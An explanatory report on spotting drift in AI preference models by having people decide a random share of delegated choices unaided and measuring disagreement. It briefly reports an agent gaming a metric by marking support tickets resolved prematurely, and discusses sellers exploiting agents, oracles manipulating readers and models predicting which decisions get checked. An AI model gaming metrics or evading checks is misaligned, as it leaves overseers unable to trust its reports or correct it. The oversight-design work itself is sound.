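# Using unaided human decisions to detect drift in AI models of human preferences

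## Preference models, delegation and the ways they go wrong

A preference model is a machine-learned model that predicts which option a person or group would choose or approve. AI companies use these models to train chatbots. Shops and streaming services use them to rank their catalogues, and personal assistants now rely on some form of them to buy, book and write for their users. Developers fit a preference model to people's past choices, so it describes their preferences at the time. Drift is a change over time in how well the model matches the people it serves, whatever the cause.

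One way to check for drift is to have people make a small random share of decisions without the AI's help and count how often their choices differ from the AI's. The case for this check depends on how preference models work and how little users see of the decisions they delegate.

### How a preference model works

The preference models used to train chatbots are called reward models. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model learns from many such comparisons to give any answer a score that estimates how much people would like it. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

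The usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score r and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a model scores a morning flight at 2 and an evening flight at 1 for a traveller. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that the traveller will take the morning flight 73 times in 100. Equal scores would give 50 in 100, and a difference of 2 would give 88. Training runs the calculation backwards, starting from the traveller's choices. If the traveller took the morning flight 73 times out of 100, training finds the score difference that makes this record most probable, which is very nearly 1.

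The formula does not explain why the traveller takes the evening flight the other 27 times. Sometimes the traveller may have a good reason that the model has no data on, such as a late meeting, and sometimes they may have clicked on the wrong line. An agent that always books the higher-scoring flight would be wrong in the first case and right in the second, though the record of choices looks the same in both. It therefore helps to separate what a person picks on one occasion from their settled preference, which is what they would pick with full attention. Model error (e) is the share of cases in which the AI's choice differs from the settled preference. The slip rate (s) is the share in which the person's own choice differs from it, through inattention or noise.

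A reward model also hides many factors by compressing them into a single score. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training chatbots, Lambert lists these as helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface used for the comparison. The mathematical justification for a single score is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It covers only preferences that obey certain axioms, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C). Lambert argues that human preferences satisfy essentially none of these axioms, and that they drift both during and after labelling. If so, a reward model is already somewhat out of date when it is first used.

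Reward models usually pool the choices of many people, whereas recommender systems, the software that picks what a shop or a music service shows, model individuals. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) traces how these systems moved from explicit ratings to clicks, scrolls, purchases and time spent on an item. A chatbot can also draw on conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that condenses a user's past ChatGPT conversations into a memory for later ones, so that someone who once mentioned being vegetarian gets vegetarian meal plans without asking again. The memory and the language model that draws on it together act as a preference model, because they predict what this user would want, even if the system contains no Bradley-Terry score.

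### Decisions handed to an agent

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, so that a system acts on the user's behalf. Users' instructions tend to be short and vague, so the system also has discretion. If a user asks for a hotel near the conference, for example, the agent has to choose the price, distance and cancellation terms. A delegated decision is a choice like these that the AI both makes and carries out.

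Consumer products of this sort reached a wide public in autumn 2026. OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT, on 29 September. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that dots browse the web, send emails and make purchases, and that OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan on 2 December. OpenAI's announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, promises that dots "learn what matters to you, get things done your way".

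Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a rival agent in similar terms. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse agent in its first six weeks, and that a quarter of them use it daily. Shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200.

According to Abdollahpouri and colleagues, a decision is better suited to an agent when the person can state the preference in advance, a machine can verify the outcome, and the stakes are low or the decision is easy to reverse. Reordering the usual printer paper meets all three conditions, whereas planning a honeymoon meets none. People's willingness to delegate partly follows these conditions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience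 of AI, each of whom judged one scenario from each of nine areas of life. Respondents were more willing to hand over communication and travel than health or professional matters, and many who would let an AI do most of a task still wanted oversight or the final say. These are stated preferences about imagined cases, but they suggest that people will delegate purchases, bookings and replies first, and that many will expect to approve the agent's decisions.

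### Four causes of drift

Take an assistant that makes purchases, bookings and replies for the staff of an organisation, and suppose it starts out well matched to them.

The staff may change. An employee who always took the cheapest flight becomes a parent and would now pay more to be home by evening. In Bradley-Terry terms, the true difference between the cheap flight and the convenient one has gone from 1 to −1, while the model still has it at 1. The employee would once have agreed with the assistant's booking 73 times in 100 and would now agree 27 times. (Some changes of this kind may come from the assistant itself, since the options it books and shows can shape what people come to want.)

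A preference model's overall error rate can rise when the mix of cases changes, even if the model and everyone's preferences stay the same. Suppose the model is wrong on 4% of familiar decisions and 14% of unfamiliar ones, such as choosing hotels in countries where the organisation has never worked. If 10% of decisions are unfamiliar, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%. If the organisation then opens an office abroad and the unfamiliar share rises to 40%, the error rate becomes 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 14% = 8%.

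A third cause is a change to the model. At least six entries in ChatGPT's release notes between 22 September and 26 October 2026 introduce or update a model. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra at launch, but by early November they were to choose a model for each task from a range that included the newer GPT-6.1 Terra (Sood, 2026, *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*). OpenAI made these changes public, but nothing in a user's own routine marks the day their dot switches models. An OpenAI employee said Terra has a more pleasant personality. Most users may welcome that, but it may still be wrong for a finance officer who writes two-line replies. OpenAI tracks the general competence of its agents with LifeVal, an evaluation that, according to Forlini, covers tasks such as booking classes and ordering groceries. A model could score better on such tasks and still be a worse match for a particular office.

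Finally, an outside party or the agent itself may learn to exploit the model's errors. A hotel chain might discover that assistants favour listings with the word "refundable" in the title, and add the word regardless of the actual refund terms. Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect sellers to try to influence agents with inflated product data and synthetic content, much as websites try to influence search engines, but theirs is a position paper and does not measure this behaviour. Mittal and colleagues describe a user who judged a customer-support agent by how fast it resolved tickets. The agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problem was fixed. Both kinds of behaviour are gaming, which means scoring well on a preference model or a check without serving the preferences it stands for.

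These causes change different things. When the organisation opens its foreign office, the mix of cases the model receives as inputs changes, but the right answer to any given case stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. When the employee becomes a parent, the right answer to the same request for the same route changes, which is concept drift. A software update changes only the model's choices. Sellers who exploit the model also change its inputs, but they do so deliberately to target its weak points.

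Whether a change counts as a change in the input or in the right answer depends on what the system records. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for take-out that is still open tonight. The right answer is a restaurant in Singapore while the user is visiting, and one in California after the trip. If the system includes the user's location in the input, the input has changed, but if it relies on an old note that the user is in Singapore, the input looks identical and the right answer has changed. This matters because an organisation can detect a new mix of cases from its logs alone, but it can't detect a changed answer to an unchanged request until a person supplies a fresh answer.

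### Why ordinary feedback misses drift

Products already collect reactions in the form of corrections, approvals and complaints. All of them are weak evidence about drift.

Most delegated decisions draw no reaction from users, and a developer who counts them as successes is assuming that users who don't object approve. The study by Mittal and colleagues casts doubt on that assumption. They asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to recall a time when an agent had failed them in a delegated task, and only 36 described a specific failure. The researchers then showed participants written scenarios of particular failures, and many recognised things that had happened to them. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery had experienced it, yet no participant had named it unprompted. Across 23 types of failure, those that participants judged more severe were also those they judged harder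 to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). That correlation is based on the impressions of 14 to 17 raters for each type, not on how often users actually missed the failures. The gap between what participants recalled and what they recognised is more direct evidence, and it comes from heavy users, who should be better than most at spotting failures.

User approvals are a limited check on a model's choices because they show only that a choice was acceptable. Subscribers in the United States can approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. If a user approves a $210 hotel, we still don't know whether they would have picked it from the full list, which they never saw. The new parent may well approve the cheap flight out of habit or haste. A listing that misled the model can also mislead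 the user, who reads the same words. And few employees know which hotel would suit them best in an unfamiliar city.

Complaints carry more information, but they arrive late. An employee finds out only on arrival, perhaps six weeks after the booking, that the hotel is on the wrong side of town. Some employees never complain. In the same study, participants who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious than those who had only imagined it, and were more willing to delegate again. People may get used to failures, or those who mind them most may have stopped using agents; the data do not distinguish between these explanations. In either case, complaints can hold steady or fall while the model becomes a worse match for people's preferences.

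### The running example

Suppose the organisation has 50 staff and the assistant handles 40 decisions a day for each of them, 2,000 in all. Model error is 5% and the slip rate is 10%. The withholding rate (b), the share of decisions that go to a person instead of the assistant, is 5%. These figures are invented for illustration.

On an ordinary day, the assistant's choice is wrong in about 100 of the 2,000 cases. The staff decide 100 cases themselves, two each. If model error rises to 8%, as it did when the foreign office opened, the assistant makes 60 more wrong choices a day. If the first complaint took six working weeks to arrive, there would be 1,800 extra wrong choices by then. Among the 100 withheld cases, the same rise adds about three model errors a day, while the staff make about ten slips of their own.

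The central question is whether those few extra disagreements are enough to show that the preference model no longer matches people's preferences, and to show it soon enough without taking too much of their time.

The assistant first records what it would do in each case, before anyone knows who will decide. This record is its committed choice. A random draw then withholds one case in twenty from the assistant, and a person makes an unaided decision, without seeing the assistant's choice, ranking or reasons for that case. The disagreement rate (d) is the share of withheld cases in which the two choices differ. A statistical detector raises an alarm when d rises by more than chance would explain. Someone then has to work out what changed, because the remedy depends on the cause. Fresh answers from the staff will repair the model if their preferences have changed, but will do little if a seller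 keeps rewriting its listings.

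## Withholding decisions at random

### One decision, step by step

An employee asks the assistant for a hotel in Lisbon for a two-night conference. The assistant finds 60 hotels with available rooms and chooses one. Before booking, it records its choice in a log that neither it nor the employee can alter. The entry also includes the request, the 60 options with their prices at the time, the model version and the type of case.

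A random number generator outside the assistant then produces a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.05, as it is in 95% of cases, the assistant books its hotel as usual. Otherwise the software withholds the decision and shows the employee the same 60 hotels in an order unrelated to the assistant's scores. The employee picks one and books it. The software compares the two choices only after the booking, then logs whether they agree and the withholding rate for that case.

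If the draw came before the commitment, the assistant might treat withheld cases differently, even by accident. For example, a developer might have the assistant skip a compute-heavy final search when a person will decide anyway. The log would then contain worse choices than the assistant makes when it acts.

Choices of hotel are easy to compare, but two replies to the same email almost never match word for word. The organisation has to decide in advance what counts as agreement, because someone who makes up the rule after reading both replies can explain away almost any disagreement. For an invitation, the rule might be that both replies give the same answer and propose the same date.

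The organisation could instead ask employees from time to time to describe what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI better through choices than through written prompts. As few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as a prompt did. When participants could choose between the two methods, they often picked the less accurate one.

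Employees may not decide every randomly drawn case unaided. An employee who puts the Lisbon question to another chatbot has not made an unaided decision, especially if that chatbot runs on the same underlying model. Employees may also hand awkward cases back to the assistant, which is wrong on 14% of unfamiliar cases and 4% of the others. If they return half of the unfamiliar cases, the model error measured on the remaining cases is 4.5% instead of 5% before the foreign office opens, and 6.5% instead of 8% afterwards. The measured rise is then 2 percentage points instead of 3, so the log needs to record the cases that employees return as well as those they decide.

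### Where the idea comes from

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed putting a "human in the counterfactual loop" for autonomous systems that trade assets or run heavy machinery and make too many decisions for a person to review. Whenever such a system needs human judgment, it has a tiny probability of consulting a person, 0.001% in Christiano's illustration. Otherwise it predicts what the person would have told it and acts on the prediction. At that rate, the organisation's assistant would consult someone about once every 50 working days. Christiano kept the probability above zero because the answers train the predictor and the occasional consultation keeps the person sharp.

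Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* presents the scheme as a variant of ordinary machine learning. Developers normally label their examples before they release a system. Christiano instead proposes labeling a small random subset of live cases, chosen after the system has made its decision, and continuing to train on them. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, the cases that people check cannot differ noticeably from the rest. The system therefore has no way, when it makes a decision, to do well on checked cases and badly on the others.

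This guarantee applies to typical behaviour. If the assistant makes one disastrous purchase a year, there is a 95% chance that the draw leaves that decision to the assistant.

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke used a similar draw against a different danger. An oracle, in their terms, is an AI that can only answer questions. Its answers may still change the world, and training might reward answers that manipulate the people who read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a "counterfactual oracle" that earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer:

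R = I × S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, and I is 1 if the software hides the answer and 0 if people read it. S is a scoring rule that gives the highest average score when o equals the expected value of F. When the software hides an answer, an automatic system waits for the true value and scores the answer against it. The oracle therefore gets the highest reward by best forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, and it can't increase its reward by influencing readers.

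Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company on course for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the network's published prediction was 6. They trained the network only on hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. Training on published predictions would have pulled the forecast for this company towards 10.5, where prediction and result coincide (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). That forecast would be accurate only because publishing it raised the profit from 6 to 10.5. Something similar can happen when developers judge an assistant by people's approval of its choices, because showing people a choice can influence whether they approve it.

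Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, pointed out that the two proposals share the method of training on randomly selected cases whose correct answers the system has not influenced. Dai also listed problems the method leaves open, such as poor performance while the system is still adjusting to new conditions.

Drift monitoring uses the same random draw and hidden answer, but to measure drift. Christiano wanted training data that would keep a very capable system in line with human judgment, and Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted to remove a reward for manipulation. A drift monitor works even if the preference model learns nothing from withheld decisions and receives no reward for them. But it needs many more human answers, because it has to estimate a rate and detect when that rate changes, and one answer every 50 days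 is far too few for that. The organisation can also train the model on the answers later, since the assistant committed to each choice before the human answered.

### Why the draw has to be random

Many AI systems already pass some decisions to people, though seldom at random. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) lists reasons why real systems may withhold advice, including model uncertainty and task difficulty. It helps users when an assistant asks because it is unsure, but if people see only those cases, they never see the errors the model makes with confidence.

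Suppose the assistant marks 200 of its 2,000 daily decisions as uncertain. It is wrong on 14% of these, or 28, and on 4% of the 1,800 confident ones, or 72, which gives the usual 100 errors. The organisation gives staff 100 of the uncertain decisions each day, and they find that the assistant was wrong on about 14. (This ignores the staff's own mistakes.) Then a hotel chain adds the word "refundable" to all its listings, and the error rate on confident decisions doubles to 8%. The assistant now makes 172 errors a day, but staff still find about 14 in their 100 decisions. A random draw of 100 from all 2,000 decisions would have contained about 5 errors before the change and 8.6 after it.

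A fixed schedule has a similar weakness. If the software withholds everyone's first two decisions each morning, it may collect mostly replies to overnight email and hardly any bookings. A model could also learn the schedule. An ordinary random number generator is enough to prevent accidental bias, and Christiano doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure one for this purpose. If the organisation worries that the model might predict which decisions will be withheld, it should keep the generator and its settings where the model can't access them.

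Random does not have to mean equal. An organisation may want to withhold uncertain cases more often, since errors are more common there. Say it withholds 20% of the uncertain decisions (40 a day) and one in 30 of the confident ones (60 a day). Staff would then find 5.6 + 2.4 = 8 errors in 100 on average, which overstates the true rate of 5%. The remedy is to count each withheld case as many times as there are decisions that it stands for. An uncertain case stands for 5 decisions and a confident one for 30, so the estimate is (5.6 × 5 + 2.4 × 30) / 2,000 = 5%. In general:

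estimated disagreement rate = (1/N) × Σ (Dᵢ / bᵢ)

N is the total number of decisions, withheld or not. The sum includes only the withheld ones. Dᵢ is 1 if the two choices differ in case i and 0 if they agree, and bᵢ is the withholding rate for that type of case. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

| How the 100 daily cases are chosen | Errors found before the change | Errors found after | Estimated rate after weighting |
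|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain decisions only | 14 | 14 | No estimate possible |
| Equal random draw | 5 | 8.6 | 5%, then 8.6% |
| 40 uncertain, 60 confident, at random | 8 | 10.4 | 5%, then 8.6% |

Weighting also prevents false alarms when someone changes the rates. If a manager shifts the mix to 60 uncertain and 40 confident cases, the raw count rises from 8 to 10 although the model is no worse, while the weighted estimate stays at 5%. The drawback is that a single case can move the estimate further. Before that shift, one disagreement on a confident decision moves the day's weighted estimate by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point under an equal draw. Weighting also cannot account for a type of case that the draw never selects, because the formula would have to divide by zero.

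### Choosing and approving

Showing the employee the assistant's hotel and asking whether it is right would be simpler, but if the employee agreed, nobody could tell whether seeing the assistant's choice had influenced them. For this reason, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) recorded each worker's choice before showing the AI's recommendation.

Seeing a model's suggestions can influence people's decisions greatly when several answers are plausible, as they often are with preferences. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a study in which 410 annotators assigned themes to passages from recorded community conversations. In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 passages about health and vaccination in New York. Of the labels that GPT-4 proposed, 40% won a majority among annotators who had not seen them, compared with 81–87% among annotators who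 had, depending on how the screen presented them. The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the human labels. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, even though GPT-4's own labels were identical in both cases. Annotators with suggestions also took longer per passage, partly because they had an extra question to answer.

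AI recommendations may have less influence on professionals making consequential decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where an algorithm recommended either cash bail or release without payment, and a random draw determined whether the judge saw the recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of the 943 cases where it was hidden and 24.5% of the 948 where it was shown. Seeing the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, so the extra agreement is not evidence that the algorithm was right. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, also finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. But AI can still influence experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology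 experts made an estimate on their own, then another with an AI's estimate in view. They gave the AI's estimate a mean weight of 0.51, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it.

These differences affect how much drift an organisation would see. In the labelling experiment, 60% of GPT-4's labels failed to win a majority when annotators worked unaided and 13–19% failed after annotators had seen them, so between two-thirds and four-fifths of the disagreement disappeared. In Dane County, about a fifth disappeared. Suppose that drift adds three disagreements per 100 unaided decisions, and that approval hides new disagreements in the same proportion as old ones. The organisation would then see about 2.4 of the three if its staff behaved like the judge, and one or fewer if they behaved like the annotators.

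Telling reviewers to check carefully may not solve this. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants stated how likely each answer was, saw GPT-4's answer and argument, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was usually but not always right; it was right on 75% of the questions. After their research they were more confident in its answer than before, even where it was wrong. Ten other people did the same research without AI and got 73% right, compared with 73–74% in the main groups. The comparison group was small and its scores varied widely, but there is no sign in these results that seeing the AI's answer first made people better judges of it.

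In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people questioned a weaker chatbot before giving a final answer. The odds they gave the chatbot's answer rose by an average factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. So they could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but they still moved towards the wrong ones.

A recommendation can also change how much evidence people ask for without changing how often they are right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help. Others got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without an explanation, and one group could explore the evidence with AI tools but got no recommendation. The researchers calculated each person's threshold as

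c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes that the person accepted, F is the share of false ones they accepted, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means that the person says yes on less evidence. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But c was 0.19 lower with a recommendation than with no help, and 0.34 lower when an explanation came with it. Without a recommendation there was no significant shift. This is a reason to hide the assistant's explanations as well as its choice.

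In both of those recommendation groups, the threshold also fell between the training round and the test round. The experiment was short and used puzzles, but if reviewers' thresholds fell in a similar way at work, the approval rate could rise month after month because reviewers were becoming easier to satisfy, even if the model had not changed.

Approving usually takes less effort than objecting, too. An employee who rejects the Lisbon hotel has to find another. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. When participants had to correct each figure they rejected, they rejected fewer and let more errors through. People with a favourable view of AI also missed more errors. A withheld decision removes the difference in effort, since the employee has to choose a hotel whether or not the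 assistant chose well.

### Options that the assistant has already filtered

The comparison's reliability depends on the list that the employee chooses from. Suppose the assistant cuts the 60 hotels to a shortlist of five, and the employee sees only those. In one booking out of ten, the shortlist omits the hotel that the employee would have picked from the full list. If the employee and the assistant both pick the best of the five, the log shows agreement even though the assistant has failed to match the employee's settled preference. The disagreement rate may not change even if the shortlist gradually gets worse.

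A second random draw among the withheld bookings could measure the damage. Half of the employees would get the shortlist and half would get all 60 hotels. If the disagreement rate were 15% with the shortlist and 24% with the full list, the filter would be the likely cause of the nine-point gap. But part of the gap might come from the length of the full list, because people who read 60 listings probably make more slips than people who read five.

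Filtering can take less visible forms. The assistant may leave an awkward request out of the email summary that the employee reads. An earlier choice can also narrow a later one, as when the assistant books a late flight and only the airport hotels still have someone at reception. Some decisions never enter the draw at all. If the assistant archives an invitation without treating it as a decision, there is no committed choice to withhold. An organisation can cover that gap by drawing from the incoming messages, so that an employee sometimes gets an untouched message, with "archive" as one of the possible answers.

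### The procedure in use

The closest example in current use is the marking of school exams in Texas. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a scoring engine marked all 9.7 million written answers in that spring's reading and language tests. The system then sent a random sample of about 10% of the answers to human scorers, who did not see the engine's mark. The human mark became final, and staff monitored the results daily.

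Texas also uses selective sampling, which it keeps separate from the random sample. Answers that looked unusual, or on which the engine had low confidence, went to human scorers too. Including the random sample, people marked about 28% of answers. The engine performed poorly on the low-confidence answers but met all of the agency's performance criteria on the random sample, so judging it by the low-confidence answers alone would have greatly underestimated it. The random sample doesn't cover certain answers, such as essays of fewer than nine words, which the engine scores as zero and no person routinely checks, so it would not reveal any errors in those scores.

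The agency also uses the random sample to correct for drift. During the test period, its contractor retrains the engine on the human marks so that it reflects how students are writing and how people are marking that year. The contractor holds back about 15% of the sample to test the retrained engine. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers if the engine does not match human scoring well enough.

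The Dane County trial also hid recommendations at random, but a judge made every decision, and the trial was designed to test whether the algorithm helped. No published trial seems to have tested the whole procedure on delegated personal choices such as purchases or bookings. Cost may be one obstacle. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that in medicine, the correct answers needed to tell whether a deployed model has got worse are often late, expensive or unavailable.

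Texas also has a shared standard for scoring answers, which an office lacks. Its human scorers work from a written rubric and have to pass a qualifying test before they mark anything. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires the engine's scores to agree with theirs as often as the human scorers agree with one another. An employee choosing a hotel in Lisbon has no rubric, and no colleague can say what the right answer was.

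## How reliable an unaided human decision is

Suppose the assistant has committed to a Lisbon hotel near the station, and the employee who needs the room then picks one by the river. The model may be wrong, but the employee may also have made a slip, not heard about the building work next to the river hotel, or had no firm preference between the two. The interpretation of the disagreement rate therefore depends on how reliable the employee's choices are.

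### How often people contradict themselves

The simplest way to estimate slips is to ask the same person the same question again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asking members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and participants could complete up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The software shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions so that participants would not remember their earlier answers.

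The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. For each repeated comparison, the researchers identified the patient each person usually chose and counted how often that person chose the other one. On average, this happened 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when some facts favoured one patient and some the other. People who weighed more facts at once were also less consistent.

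This share is close to a slip rate, but it excludes mistakes that a person makes every time and includes changes of mind. Some participants seemed to change how they decided, relying more on the facts that mattered most to them. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which from choices alone. An organisation investigating an alarm faces the same problem.

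Inconsistent people were also harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on each participant's choices and tested it on other choices by the same person. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable both in their answers and in their apparent way of deciding than for the 147 who were stable in both. A language model trained on everyone's pooled answers was less accurate for all groups, but the gap between the unstable and stable groups was only 5 points. For the unstable group, the individual networks usually became less accurate as more questions separated the test choices from the training choices. Part of the 16-point gap must come from the test itself, because a correct prediction of what someone usually prefers counts as an error whenever that person chooses differently.

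Everyday choices may be even less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own questions, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 74% of the comparisons where they had first called one reply much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny. Answers of "about the same" the second time also counted as inconsistent, so the true rate of reversals may be lower than 32%.

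Agreement between two answers is not the same as the reliability of one. If a person choosing between two options slips with probability s each time, independently, the two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip:

share of changed answers = 2s(1 − s)

A person who departs from their settled preference 10% of the time, the slip rate in the running example, contradicts themselves on 18% of repeated questions. The 32% of changed answers in the chatbot comparisons would correspond to a slip rate of 20%.

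A person may also answer inconsistently because they have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats it as a likely sign that a person has no real attitude when their answers agree over time no better than chance. Answers that vary with the wording suggest a preference formed on the spot, and those that vary with the order of the options suggest carelessness. If the employee has no preference between the two Lisbon hotels, neither choice is an error, but the log still records a disagreement.

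### Measuring a model against a person's own consistency

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question again, so a model that predicts their answers can't be expected to reach 100% accuracy. Researchers who build digital twins, language models set up to answer as a particular person would, therefore compare a twin's accuracy with how consistently the person repeats their own answers.

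*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) put about 500 questions to 2,058 Americans over several weeks. The last round repeated 88 earlier questions, including 40 about whether to buy a product at a stated price. People matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. A language model given each person's other answers predicted their answers to these 88 questions with an average accuracy of 71.7%, or about 88% of the accuracy people achieved.

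That ratio makes the twins look better than they are, because the scoring gave partial credit for near misses on numerical questions and random guessing scored 59.2%. The twins covered about 12.5 of the 22.5 points between guessing and people's own consistency, or just over half. Newer models have done no better on these tasks, scoring 67.8% to 72.0% in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026). Zhang and Ma also found that the twins' answers to individual questions correlated only weakly with people's real answers, mostly below 0.30. Using the same data, Wang, Hunt and colleagues found in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) that twins can reproduce average results but provide little information about who differs from the average. An office assistant with this weakness could serve the typical employee well but book the wrong flights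 for the new parent.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer speak with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) then answered survey questions as each participant. It matched 69.4% of their answers on politics, religion, family and similar topics, and 72.8% when it also had their answers to other surveys. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their own answers. Giving the most common answer to each question would have matched 59.3%.

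The interviews did not help predict choices in games where participants divided or risked real money. The average error was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as from predicting the group average for everyone. When participants played the games again, their choices differed from their original ones by an average of 0.21. Purchases and bookings also involve real money, so a model that predicts stated opinions well may not predict these decisions well.

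Test-retest consistency is a useful benchmark, but a model can exceed it. If a person slips 10% of the time, their two answers agree 82% of the time, whereas a model that always picked their settled preference would agree with a single answer 90% of the time. A model that agreed with a single answer only 82% of the time would pick against the settled preference in 10% of cases, as often as the person does. Agreement between people should not serve as an upper limit either. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, an automated judge agreed with individual human preferences 72.4% of the time, while two people who compared the same pair agreed 59.1% of the time, though the second figure rests on only 154 pairs.

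### From model errors to disagreements

In a choice between two options, the assistant and the employee disagree when exactly one of them departs from the employee's settled preference. If both depart from it, they land on the same wrong option and agree. The assistant is wrong and the employee right with probability e(1 − s). The employee slips and the assistant is right with probability s(1 − e). Adding the two gives the disagreement rate:

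d = e(1 − s) + s(1 − e) = e + s − 2es

This assumes that slips are independent of model errors. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) derives the same relationship for classifiers and unreliable labels.

In the running example, model error is 5% and the slip rate is 10%, so the disagreement rate is d = 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 14%. On average, 100 withheld cases produce 14 disagreements, of which 9.5 are slips by the staff and only 4.5 are errors by the assistant. If model error triples to 15%, the disagreement rate rises only to 0.15 + 0.10 − 0.03 = 22%. The smaller rise in model error after the foreign office opened, from 5% to 8%, would bring the disagreement rate to 16.4%.

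Slips thus raise the starting level and shrink any change in model error by a factor of 1 − 2s.

| Slip rate | Disagreement at 5% model error | Disagreement at 15% model error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 18.5% | 9 points |
| 10% | 14% | 22% | 8 points |
| 20% | 23% | 29% | 6 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none |

An organisation that knows the slip rate, s, can calculate the model's error rate, e, from the rate at which staff and the model disagree, d, using e = (d − s) / (1 − 2s). The result is sensitive to mistakes about s. If staff slip 12% of the time and the organisation believes the figure is 10%, it will estimate a true model error of 5% as 7.25%. A slip rate that grows over the months, as it might when people lose practice, would look like drift in the model.

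When there are 60 hotels to choose from rather than two options, an assistant and an employee who are both wrong usually pick different hotels. If they never pick the same wrong one, the formula becomes d = e + s − es, which gives 14.5% and 23.5% instead of 14% and 22%. The correction is small because they are rarely both wrong at once.

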